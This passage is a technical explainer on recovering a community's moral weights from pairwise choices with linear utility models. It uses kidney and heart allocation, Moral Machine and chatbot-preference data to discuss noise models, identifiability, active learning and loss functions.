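# Recovering a community's moral weights from pairwise judgements with linear utility models

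## What is being estimated, and from what data

Researchers who want a decision rule to reflect a community's moral views often start by asking people to choose between two options, such as two patients who need the same kidney, two charities that could use the same delivery of food, or two answers from a chatbot. A statistical model scores each option as a weighted sum of its recorded properties, and the researchers estimate the weights, one for each property, that best reproduce people's choices. A computer can then apply these weights to cases that no participant saw.

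Kidney allocation is a common test case. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and a computer program chooses the swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues explain in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) that the program often relies on priority numbers that a committee has set ad hoc. They proposed learning the numbers from people's choices between patients, and using them only to break ties between plans that give a kidney to the same number of people. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues note in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) that studies of moral preferences often use such pairwise comparisons.

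### One comparison

Suppose one kidney is available and two patients need it. Patient A would gain 15 years of life from the transplant and has waited three years for it. Patient B would gain 10 years of life and has waited four. A participant reads both descriptions and says who should get the kidney.

Each patient is an *option*, one of the two things compared. A *feature* is a recorded, numerical property of an option, here the life-years gained and the years waiting. A *weight* is the number that multiplies a feature in the score of an option. If the score is nothing more than the sum of each feature times its weight, it is a *linear utility*:

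u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

With weights of 0.10 per life-year gained and 0.20 per year waiting, patient A scores 0.10 × 15 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.1, and patient B scores 0.10 × 10 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.8. Patient A is ahead by 0.3.

Subtracting the features first gives the same answer. Patient A has 5 more life-years and 1 year less of waiting, and 0.10 × 5 − 0.20 × 1 = 0.3. The *feature difference* is the features of one option minus those of the other, here +5 and −1. A linear model uses only this difference to compare two options, so a feature on which the patients are equal has no effect, and neither does anything that adds the same amount to both scores.

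This is convenient, but it assumes that people judge a choice between gaining 25 years and gaining 20 the same way as a choice between gaining 5 years and gaining none. Many people would see those as very different choices. The model can treat them differently if the researcher adds features such as the square of the life-years, because the score only has to be linear in the features it receives. In one kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) added the patients' raw feature values to the differences and found no improvement in fit.

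### A true score plus noise

Patient A leads by 0.3, but a participant may still choose the other patient, because people can answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler and colleagues showed participants the same six kidney comparisons up to twenty times each over two weeks. Participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on the three that divided them.

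The standard way to allow for this is to suppose that each option has a true score and that, at the moment of choosing, a random amount of noise shifts it. The participant picks whichever option comes out higher. Patient A therefore wins if the noise does not overturn the lead, and the chance of that depends only on the size of the lead:

P(A chosen over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms. It equals one half when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as the lead grows. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses this general form and treats the two most widely used models as special cases.

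The *logistic model* takes F to be the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the lead. For a lead of 0.3 it gives 1/(1 + e^−0.3) = 0.574, so a participant with these weights would choose patient A in about 57% of such comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry model with features added. In the original version, each option has a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Setting each strength to e raised to the option's score gives the logistic formula.

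The *probit model*, also known as the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses normally distributed noise instead. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives the noise on each option a variance of ½, so the difference between two noise terms has variance 1 and F is the standard normal distribution. The same lead of 0.3 now gives a probability of 0.618. Dividing both weights by about 1.6 would reduce the lead to about 0.19 and bring the probability back to 0.574. For close comparisons, then, the two models differ mostly in scale. At large leads, the logistic model gives a higher probability of choosing the option with lower utility.

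There is some evidence that noise behaves roughly as these models assume. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights for each participant and found that people answered repeated divisive comparisons more consistently when the fitted scores for the two patients were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). But the repeated answers were also used to fit the weights, so part of that correlation may come from the fitting itself.

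A choice probability reflects how reliably people pick one option over the other, not the ratio of the options' worth. A small but obvious advantage can produce a very reliable choice. Odds of 574 to 426 therefore do not mean that the participant values patient A 1.35 times as much as patient B. Similarly, Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient's societal value is nine times higher.

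### Exchange rates and units

The ratio of two weights is easier to interpret than either weight alone. In the example, 0.20 divided by 0.10 is 2, so one extra year of waiting makes up for two fewer life-years. This ratio is the *exchange rate* between the features, and it marks the point of indifference. If one patient has two more life-years than another but has waited one year less, the two tie and the model predicts an even split.

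Now suppose the hospital records waiting time in months instead of years. The patients and the participants' opinions haven't changed, so the model must make the same predictions as before. The weight on waiting therefore falls to 0.20/12, or about 0.017 per month. This raises life-years' share of the total weight from a third to 86%, so anyone who reads the weights as shares of moral importance would wrongly conclude that life-years had come to matter much more.

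One apparent way to compare weights across features is to measure each feature as a fraction of its range. In the second of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, life-years gained ran from 0 to 25 and waiting time from 1 to 7 years. A weight of 0.10 per life-year becomes 2.5 for the whole range, and a weight of 0.20 per year of waiting becomes 1.2.

| How the features are measured | Weight on life-years | Weight on waiting | Life-years' share of total weight | Life-years per year of waiting |
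|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in years | 0.10 | 0.20 | 33% | 2 |
| Waiting in months | 0.10 | 0.017 | 86% | 2 |
| Each feature as a fraction of its range | 2.5 | 1.2 | 68% | 2 |

The share is now 68%, and including patients who had waited 15 years would change it again, because the common scale depends on an arbitrary range instead of an arbitrary unit. Only the exchange rate in the last column stays the same, once the units are converted back. Researchers can therefore compare exchange rates between people or between studies, but not raw weights, and a statement such as "life expectancy accounts for two thirds of the decision" means little unless the scale is also given.

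Exchange rates are unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero, because a small error in that weight can make the ratio enormous or flip its sign. It then makes more sense to invert the ratio, or to report that the feature in the denominator hardly mattered.

### What the overall size of the weights reflects

A second participant might have weights of 1.0 per life-year and 2.0 per year waiting. Her exchange rate is also 2, and she favours the same patient as the first participant in every comparison. But patient A's utility lead is 3 for her instead of 0.3, so the logistic model predicts that she will choose patient A 95% of the time.

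She may care ten times as much about life-years and waiting as the first participant, or she may care exactly as much and answer with a tenth of the noise, because she took more time or found the descriptions clearer. The model cannot distinguish these explanations because the predicted probability depends only on the product β × v, where v is the strength of her concerns and β is her *choice precision*, meaning how consistently she picks the option with the higher score. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the predictions unchanged. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses such a precision parameter to scale everyone's weights up or down together. As it grows, choices become fully predictable.

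Researchers usually deal with the problem by fixing the overall size of the weights. Boerstler and colleagues rescale each participant's weights so that their squares sum to 1, while Ge and colleagues assume weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Either convention keeps a very consistent participant from being mistaken for one who feels very strongly, but it also erases any real differences in how strongly people feel. Pairwise choices alone do not contain enough information to separate consistency from strength of feeling.

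### Two ways of being wrong

A fit can aim to predict choices or to recover the weights, and Ge and colleagues define an error for each aim. *Prediction error* is the share of comparisons on which the fitted weights and the true weights pick different options. *Weight error* is the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones.

The kidney example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the true weights are 0.10 and 0.20, as before, but the fit returns 0.10 and 0.30. The fitted exchange rate is then three life-years per year of waiting instead of two, an error of 50%. The two sets of weights disagree only when a patient's advantage in life-years is between two and three times the disadvantage in waiting. For instance, a patient with five more life-years and two years less of waiting scores 0.1 higher than the other patient under the true weights but 0.1 lower under the fitted weights.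 In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, life-years could take five values (0, 5, 10, 20 or 25) and waiting time four (1, 3, 5 or 7). If both patients' values are drawn at random from those lists and nothing else differs, the fitted weights give the wrong choice in 30 of the 400 possible pairings, or 7.5%.

That result may be good enough for a program that only has to break ties among patients like these, but it is poor for someone who wants to report the weight a community gives to a year of waiting. Ge and colleagues prove that low prediction error is sometimes achievable when low weight error is not, and this depends heavily on which comparisons people see.

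Prediction error here is measured against the true scores, not the recorded answers. In the opening comparison, a model with exactly the right weights would predict patient A but still disagree with about 43% of the answers, because noise reverses a lead of 0.3 that often. Low agreement with the recorded answers therefore does not prove that the weights are bad.

### Whose weights?

So far we have considered one participant with one set of true weights, but a community has many. In one of the divisive comparisons used by Boerstler and colleagues, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 and had waited seven. They also differed in body weight, expected working hours and number of elderly dependents. The first patient received 63% of the choices. Participants gave their usual answer 86% of the time on average, whereas they would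 have done so only about 63% of the time if they had all been equally torn. Most of the split therefore came from disagreement between participants rather than from indecision.

A *pooled fit* estimates one set of weights from everybody's judgements, ignoring who made them. A logistic model fitted this way treats all disagreement between people as noise. Freedman and colleagues used a pooled fit, and *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that this assumes people's preferences are similar enough for a single utility function to describe. Noothigattu and colleagues instead used the *average of individual weights*, fitting weights for each person and taking the mean. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), kept the individual models separate and had them vote on each decision. These three methods can give different answers from the same data,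 so "the community's weights" has no meaning until somebody chooses a definition.

### The data

Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from four datasets, which differ greatly in how much information they contain about each person.

| Data | People | Features per option | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 1,303,778 | 23 | about 14 on average |
| Kidneys, eight fixed profiles | 289 | 3 | 28 |
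| Kidneys, repeated sessions | 52 analysed, of 82 recruited | 5 | 300 to 600 |
| 412 Food Rescue | 23 | 8 | 40–50, plus 50–100 more from 13 people |
| Community Alignment | more than 3,000 | free text, reduced to 15 | about 57, among 2,387 people |

Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Noothigattu and colleagues use features that record whether a group is inside the car or on the road, whether it is crossing legally, how many of each of twenty character types it contains, from pregnant women to dogs, and its total number of characters. The sample is very large, but a typical visitor answered fewer questions than there are weights to estimate, and Noothigattu and colleagues doubt that 14 answers are enough for an accurate model of one person.

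The kidney data come from two research projects. Freedman and colleagues described patients by three binary attributes (young or old, light or heavy drinker, otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission) and showed every participant all 28 pairs of the eight resulting profiles. Boerstler and colleagues described patients by life-years gained, years waiting, elderly dependents, working hours after the transplant and obesity, and asked 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions. Their dataset has the most detail on individual participants of any in the group, but it covers only a few dozen people recruited online.

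412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to charities. Lee and colleagues asked its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations which of two charities should get a donation, given features such as travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the weeks since the last delivery. These participants knew the work and had a stake in the outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues later reanalysed a version of the data with seven of the features and 19 people, who each made 45 comparisons.

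Community Alignment is a collection of 233,319 comparisons between chatbot responses, made by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values, because responses sampled independently tended to express the same values. The responses are plain text with no list of features, so Wojtowicz and colleagues constructed features by converting each text into numbers with a language model and reducing those to 15 interpretable dimensions. The question is also looser than in the kidney studies, because participants said which response they preferred, which is not always a moral judgement about what ought to happen.

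## Choosing features and comparisons that can reveal the weights

Before participants answer anything, the researcher chooses which features describe each option and which pairs of options to show. These choices limit what the researcher can learn from the answers. If the pairs never vary two concerns independently, the researcher can't determine their relative weights, no matter how many consistent answers participants give.

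### Raw attributes or broader dimensions

The simplest approach is to record every attribute that participants see. Noothigattu and colleagues did this for Moral Machine, counting each of the twenty character types separately. Broader dimensions let several types share a weight. Kim and colleagues (2018) described the same characters by traits such as age and sex, so an answer about a girl also provides evidence about a boy.

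Researchers can also change what people compare. Participants in the kidney studies compare patients, but Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare whole systems for allocating donor hearts. Six numbers describe each system: life-years gained per donor, one-year survival on the waiting list, the share of waiting patients who receive a heart within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that a choice between two patients mixes up people's goals for the system with the means of achieving them. The six outcomes are also far fewer than the attributes of a patient. But they don't capture moral views about individuals, such as the view that heavy drinkers should have lower priority.

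In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) suggest asking each person directly about their priorities, through text and structured questions, and then using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

Each extra feature adds another weight to estimate, and the Moral Machine model already has more weights than the number of answers a typical visitor gave. The problem gets worse if the researcher allows for interactions, in which the importance of one feature depends on the value of another. Five features form 10 pairs that might interact, and 23 features form 253.

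Without the assumption that scores add up, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for the task of finding the option with the highest total value to two people, when the researcher assumes only that more of each feature is never worse. For example, with 20 features, there are 184,756 options that do well on exactly 10. None of these is at least as good as another on every feature, so a person could approve of any subset of them without treating more of a feature as worse. Learning her view of one option therefore reveals nothing about her view of the others. If her utility is linear, 20 weights determine the values of all these options.

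Leaving features out saves questions, though if people care about an omitted feature, the weights on the remaining ones may absorb its influence.

### Features that move together

Suppose that in every comparison the patient who would gain more life-years is also younger, and that the features are scaled so that the two patients differ by the same amount, d, on both. If the weights are w₁ on life-years and w₂ on youth, the younger patient's score is higher by (w₁ + w₂)d. This difference is 2d whether the weights are (1, 1) or (2, 0), so a participant who cares equally about life-years and youth will give the same answers as one who cares only about life-years. The data can reveal the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately.

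Statisticians call this *collinearity*, and the Moral Machine features contain an exact case, because the total number of characters is the sum of the twenty separate counts. Adding 1 to all twenty character weights and subtracting 1 from the weight on the total leaves every score, and so every prediction, unchanged. The researcher therefore cannot tell from the data how much of the concern for a doctor is concern for doctors and how much is concern for one more life. To choose one set of weights, the researcher needs an extra rule, such as preferring the smallest weights that fit.

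Features that usually move together are a more common problem. Imagine that 90% of the feature differences are (1, 1) and 10% are (1, −1). The *second-moment matrix* summarises such a collection. Each entry is the average product of two feature differences, so the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8:

M = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how much the comparisons vary in different directions. The eigenvalue is 1.8 in the direction (1, 1), which corresponds to the sum of the weights, and 0.2 in the direction (1, −1), which corresponds to their difference.

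In the logistic model with small weights, all choices are close to an even split, and the variance of an estimated lead is about 4 divided by the number of comparisons that test it. Here, 90% of comparisons test w₁ + w₂ and 10% test w₁ − w₂. A standard error of 0.2 therefore takes about 111 comparisons in total for the sum and 1,000 for the difference, which is nine times as many. With larger true weights of (1, 1), 88% of answers to the common type of comparison go the same way, so each answer is less informative, and the ratio falls to about 3.8.

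Researchers who invent the options can avoid this problem. Across the 28 pairs that Freedman and colleagues used, the differences in age, drinking and health are uncorrelated, and all three eigenvalues are equal. Researchers who draw pairs from real patient records have to accept the correlations in those records.

### What a fixed set of comparisons can reveal

Often the comparisons come from an existing dataset or a random draw, and researchers cannot adjust them as they go. Ge and colleagues ask how many such comparisons are enough to make the error small when there are m features.

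Their result for prediction error is encouraging if people answer without noise. Each answer then depends only on the sign of the weighted sum of feature differences, so predicting choices amounts to finding a flat boundary between the differences that people accept and those they reject. A flat boundary can divide a sample in relatively few ways, so one that fits enough random comparisons is unlikely to do badly on new ones. To keep prediction error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the researcher needs a number of comparisons of order

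(m + log(1/δ))/ε

For an error of 5% with 95% probability, the estimated number of comparisons is 160 for five features and 520 for 23, before multiplying both by the same constant.

Noise makes the worst case much harder. The proof uses a dataset that repeats one nearly tied comparison. In the logistic model, a lead of 0.01 gives the better option a 50.25% chance of being chosen, and it would take about 108,000 answers for the majority to favour that option 95% of the time. The lead could be smaller still, so no practical number of answers is enough for every possible dataset. Mistakes on near-ties matter less than other mistakes, because the person hardly prefers one option to the other, but prediction error counts them in full. Ge and colleagues also prove that prediction becomes efficient again if the feature differences are spread out enough to make near-ties uncommon. Both the logistic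 and the probit model satisfy their condition on the noise.

Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Suppose that higher values of every feature are better, and that one option in each pair is better on all of them. Everyone chooses that option, whatever their weights. A person with weights (1, 0) gives the same answers as a person with weights (0, 1), so any estimate must be far from the truth for at least one of them, even though every non-negative set of weights predicts these choices perfectly.

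Real designs contain many comparisons that involve no trade-off. If participants prefer young patients, light drinkers and patients without a history of skin cancer, then only nine of the 28 pairs Freedman and colleagues used require a trade-off. In the other 19, one patient is at least as good on all three attributes.

Comparisons that force a trade-off may still be too coarse to distinguish participants' weights. Boerstler and colleagues used only five values for life-years and four for waiting time. When nothing else differs, the possible ratios of life-years to years of waiting include 1.67 (10 to 6) and 2.5 (5 to 2), with none in between. Two participants who treat a year of waiting as equal to 1.7 and 2.4 life-years, respectively, would therefore agree on every such comparison. Telling them apart would require comparisons in which other features also differ, or patients with different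 life-year or waiting-time values from those used.

### How noise can reveal the weights

Noise of a known form can make the weights recoverable when perfectly consistent answers would not. The frequency of each noisy answer shows how much higher one option scores than the other, while consistent answers show only which option scores higher.

Take a patient with five more life-years and one more year of waiting than the other. With weights of 0.10 and 0.20, the lead is 0.7, and the logistic model predicts that people will choose this patient 66.8% of the time. If the advantage in waiting is three years instead of one, the lead is 1.1 and the share rises to 75.0%. A researcher who observes these shares can work backwards to the leads, which gives two equations:

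5w₁ + w₂ = 0.7
5w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.1

Subtracting the first from the second gives w₂ = 0.20, and then w₁ = 0.10. One unit of the second feature is therefore worth two units of the first, and we can calculate this exchange rate from the two comparisons even though neither involved a trade-off.

The result depends on having the right noise model. Converting the same two shares into leads with the probit model gives an exchange rate of 1.9 instead of 2. If the advantage is 25 life-years instead of five, the probit model gives 1.6, because the two models differ more at large leads. People who choose a patient who is worse in every way may also have misread the question. Direct trade-offs are a safer way to estimate exchange rates.

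When the noise model is right, *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, recovers the true weights from enough data. Ge and colleagues extend an earlier result for the logistic model to a wider class of noise distributions. With n comparisons, the weight error is at most a constant times

√((m + log(1/δ))/n)

with probability 1 − δ, as long as the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix stays above some fixed positive number. The proof compares two effects. Random errors in the answers pull the estimate away from the true weights, but they mostly cancel out, so the pull shrinks as n grows. Moving away from the true weights also makes the answers less probable, which holds the estimate in place. This second effect is weak in any direction in which the comparisons hardly vary, and that is why the smallest eigenvalue matters.

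Halving the error requires four times as many comparisons. Going from five features to 23 requires about 3.3 times as many to keep the same error bound at 95% probability, if the smallest eigenvalue does not change.

### Choosing each question from earlier answers

A researcher can do much better with *active learning*, in which the answers so far determine the next comparison. Suppose a participant's exchange rate could be anywhere from 0 to 8 life-years per year of waiting. The researcher first offers a choice between a patient with four more life-years and a patient who has waited one year longer. If the participant chooses the second patient, the exchange rate must be above 4, so the researcher next raises the difference to six life-years. Each answer halves the range, which is about 0.06 wide after seven answers.

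Ge and colleagues apply the same binary search to m features. Since the weights sum to 1, there are m − 1 dimensions to search. The algorithm halves the remaining region along one dimension until it is narrow enough, then moves to the next. In the end the true weights lie inside a small box, and the algorithm returns its centre. If the answers are free of noise, a weight error of at most ε takes a number of questions of order

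m log(√m/ε)

With six features and a target error of 0.05, five halvings along each of five dimensions are enough, or about 25 questions in total. Halving the error again takes five more questions.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by much, because with d features any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. Their proof fills the space of possible weights with points far enough apart that no single estimate is within ε of two of them. The number of such points grows like (1/ε)^(d−1). If each question has three possible answers (the first option, the second, or a tie), then Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different records, and this must be at least the number of points. For six features and an error of 0.05, this gives about 14 questions, ignoring a constant.

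These figures assume that the researcher can construct any comparison the search requires. Under a similar assumption, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats choosing a comparison as choosing the direction of the feature difference. Constructing the required comparison is easy with invented patients, although some combinations of features may look implausible. It is harder with chatbot responses, because someone has to write two texts whose features differ in exactly the required way.

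They also assume noise-free answers. A single mistaken answer makes a binary search discard the half that contains the true weights. Ge and colleagues deal with this by repeating each question and following the majority. An almost even split means that the true weights lie close to the current cut, so the search along that dimension can stop. The number of repetitions grows with 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of a correct answer at the edge of the target box. For six features, an error of 0.05 and standard logistic noise, p is 0.5056 and this expression is about 32,000. For a participant with ten times the choice precision, it is still about 320. Repetition only helps if the errors are independent, which is doubtful for people who remember their previous answer.

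Other methods tolerate mistakes better. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions* (2026) describes several that track the region of weights consistent with the answers and use its centre to choose the next question. One version allows for a limited number of wrong answers, and another replaces the region with a probability distribution over weights.

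### A trial with heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues combined two methods. The first uses each question to cut the region of possible weights through its centre, for up to 30 questions. The second then eliminates candidate weights until one remains, with a guaranteed limit on the expected number of questions. In simulations with six features and no noise, the combined method needed almost as few questions as binary search, while 250 random questions were not enough to reach the target accuracy. When the simulated answers contained noise, the combined method had 30% less error than binary search. Even so, the error approached 0.35 at the highest noise level, compared with a target of 0.05.

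They then tried the method on 26 people from academic communities. Participants answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74), then 10 random questions held out from the fit to test it. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these held-out answers, or 80.0% after excluding cases that participants called too close to decide. Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing. For them, the linear model predicted 82.3% of the answers, while language models given the explanations predicted at most 79.2%. The sample is small and leaves out people who quit partway, after about eight questions on average.

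The average weights were 0.37 for life-years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and between 0.04 and 0.12 for each of the other four outcomes. Each outcome was scaled from 0 to 1 over a chosen range, so the weights would change if the ranges did. A policy optimised for these weights achieved 95% of the value of the best possible allocation in hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But a simple policy of always maximising predicted life-years achieved 92%, so the exact weights on the other outcomes made little difference for choosing an allocation policy.

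### Letting people say that they cannot decide

The heart study let participants answer that two options were too close to call. Most of the moral datasets come from forced choices, and Flanigan and Si simulated how forcing a choice may cause problems. Their simulated participants had weights on five features and were sometimes indifferent or torn between strong opposing considerations. When forced to choose, some flipped a coin, some followed their most important feature, and some favoured the option that most resembled themselves.

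The fitted weights were off by 14 to 24% of the maximum possible error. Participants who fell back on their most important feature appeared to care about it more than they really did, and those who favoured options similar to themselves had fitted weights that leaned towards their own characteristics. Decisions based on the fitted weights lost only 0.5 to 2.6% of the available value on average, but 17 to 39% in the worst individual cases.

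Letting the simulated participants report indecision also made learning faster. At a medium level of indecision, the weight error (here the sum of the absolute errors) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. When participants had to choose, the error was 0.16 after 100 questions, even though they resolved their indecision exactly as the fitted model assumed. Discarding the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34. Reporting indecision helps because an honest report of a near-tie places the exchange rate close to a particular value, rather than just above or below it. Real people may overuse the option to save effort, which the simulation does not allow for.

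### When people change their minds

Active learning chooses each question using earlier answers, so it can choose poorly if those answers no longer reflect the participant's weights. This is a concern for moral judgements because, in the kidney data of Boerstler and colleagues, many participants' weights varied significantly from one daily session to the next.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, by Keswani and colleagues, uses simulations to compare random questions with two active methods. The simulations had 50 artificial participants per setting, 3 to 15 features and up to 50 comparisons. One active method picks the pair closest to a tie under the current fit. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps a probability distribution over possible preferences and picks the question whose answer is expected to be most informative.

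Both active methods beat random questions while preferences stayed the same. The researchers then changed each participant's weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. With five features, the Bayesian method usually beat random questions again within 10 to 20 more comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

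The Bayesian method kept its advantage even at high noise levels if participants had fixed weights and made random errors when answering, but active learning had almost no advantage if the weights themselves varied from question to question. Active learning also helped less when the linear model was wrong. It still had an advantage when there were a few interactions among many features, but little or none when participants followed if-then rules. Its advantage also shrank as more of the features participants used were missing from the data.

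All of these participants were artificial, and nobody has measured how often real people behave like each type, but the results still suggest some precautions. Keswani and colleagues propose ignoring the first few answers, or giving them less weight, if people need time to form a view. They also suggest testing active learning against a fixed set of questions that were informative for previous participants, as well as against random ones. Including some random questions in every session would also let researchers check whether the actively chosen ones are helping.

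### Matching the comparisons to later decisions

Whether a set of comparisons is good enough also depends on the decisions the weights will inform. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two factors that determine how many comparisons a logistic model needs. One is the *margin*, or how far one option truly leads the other in the cases to be decided. The other is *connectivity*, or how well the collected comparisons cover the differences that matter in those cases.

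The fitted model picks the right option whenever its error in estimating the lead is smaller than the lead itself. For any threshold k, this gives a lower limit on the share of correct predictions:

share correct ≥ P(lead ≥ k) − D × C/(k²λ)

Here λ is the connectivity, C is a term that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and D is a constant. If most cases are near-ties, the first term is small for any useful k, and better coverage cannot make up for it. The margin in the formula refers to the cases in which people will use the weights, not to the comparisons in the survey, so this is not a reason for researchers to ask easy questions.

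For linear utilities, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix, rescaled by the spread of features in the cases to be decided. In the earlier example, 90% of the feature differences were (1, 1) and 10% were (1, −1). If later cases have the same mix, the connectivity is 2. If the two features keep the same spread but are uncorrelated in later cases, it falls to 0.4. Weights learned at the first hospital could therefore work well there but badly at a second, where young patients would not always gain the most life-years.

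In experiments with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Connectivity fell when good options were paired with rejected options that were either very bad or almost as good. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity improved accuracy only when the preferred options' true leads were large enough.

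They also trained four linear models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public collection of text comparisons, and tested all four models on cases from one of those collections, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Correct on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
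| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, which may explain their low connectivity and weaker results, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP had the highest connectivity but the smallest margin, and came second. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The test also took its correct answers from another AI model rather than from people. But connectivity has a practical advantage over the margin because, for linear utilities, a researcher can calculate it from the features alone, before paying anyone to answer a question.

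## Choosing the loss function

A *loss function* gives each recorded answer a penalty, which is small if the candidate weights agree with the answer and large if they don't. The researcher chooses the weights with the lowest total penalty. All the losses below depend only on v, the chosen option's utility minus the rejected option's utility under the candidate weights. If v is negative, the weights give the rejected option the higher utility.

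The choice of loss often makes little difference to predictions, but it can change the exchange rates a great deal.

### Six losses and one example

Most researchers use the logistic loss. Flanigan and Si note that work on moral comparisons usually fits the Bradley–Terry model or a closely related model. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) fits a separate logistic regression to each person's answers in the Moral Machine and kidney data. Noothigattu and colleagues used the probit model instead.

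The other losses come from machine learning. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that three popular methods for training chatbots on people's comparisons differ mainly in their loss. DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC the hinge loss and IPO the squared loss. The exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The 0-1 loss counts the answers that the weights get wrong. It is hard to minimise directly because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the other losses are used as smoother substitutes.

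Suppose that the two options in every comparison differ by one unit in one feature and are equal in the other, and that half the comparisons vary feature 1 and half vary feature 2. A participant chooses the option with more of the varied feature in 88% of the comparisons for feature 1 and 69% of those for feature 2. A logistic model with weights of 2.0 and 0.8 gives almost exactly these shares, so let's take those as the true weights. One unit of feature 1 is then worth 2.5 units of feature 2.

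| Loss | Penalty | Weight recovered from a share p | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^−v) | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.99 | 0.80 | 2.49 |
| Probit | −ln Φ(v) | Φ⁻¹(p) | 1.17 | 0.50 | 2.37 |
| Exponential | e^−v | ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.49 |
| Squared | (1 − v)² | 2p − 1 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | 1 if p is above ½, −1 if below | 1 | 1 | 1 |
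| 0-1 | 1 if v < 0, otherwise 0 | the sign only | any positive number | any positive number | undetermined |

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the ratios use unrounded weights.

### Where the numbers come from

Each comparison in the example involves only one weight, so we can find the two weights separately. If a share p of the answers favours the option with more of a feature, and the weight on that feature is w, then v is w for those answers and −w for the rest. For a loss f, the average penalty is

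p × f(w) + (1 − p) × f(−w)

For the logistic loss, the slope of this average with respect to w is 1/(1 + e^−w) − p, the predicted share minus the observed share. The average is smallest where the two are equal, at w = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. For feature 1 the odds are 0.88/0.12 = 7.33, and the weight is 1.99. For feature 2 they are 0.69/0.31 = 2.23, and the weight is 0.80. The probit loss also matches the predicted share to the observed one, but converts that share into a weight using the normal distribution.

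The exponential loss gives half the log-odds, which doesn't affect the ratio of the weights. In *Boosting Algorithms*, Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007) write the logistic loss with an extra factor of 2 so that it also gives half the log-odds. Two software packages can therefore report weights of different sizes for the same model.

For the squared loss, the average penalty is p(1 − w)² + (1 − p)(1 + w)². Its slope is 2(w − (2p − 1)), so the penalty is smallest at w = 2p − 1. The weight is therefore proportional to the share's distance from 50%. A share of 88% gives feature 1 a weight of 0.76, and a share of 69% gives feature 2 half that, 0.38. In the logistic model, the later percentage points require a larger increase in the lead, because people already choose the better option most of the time.

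The hinge loss penalises any lead smaller than 1. For w between −1 and 1, the average penalty is 1 − (2p − 1)w, which falls as w grows if p is above one half. Once w exceeds 1, the answers that agree with the weight incur no penalty, while the penalty on the others keeps growing. The minimum is therefore at w = 1, whether p is 69% or 88%.

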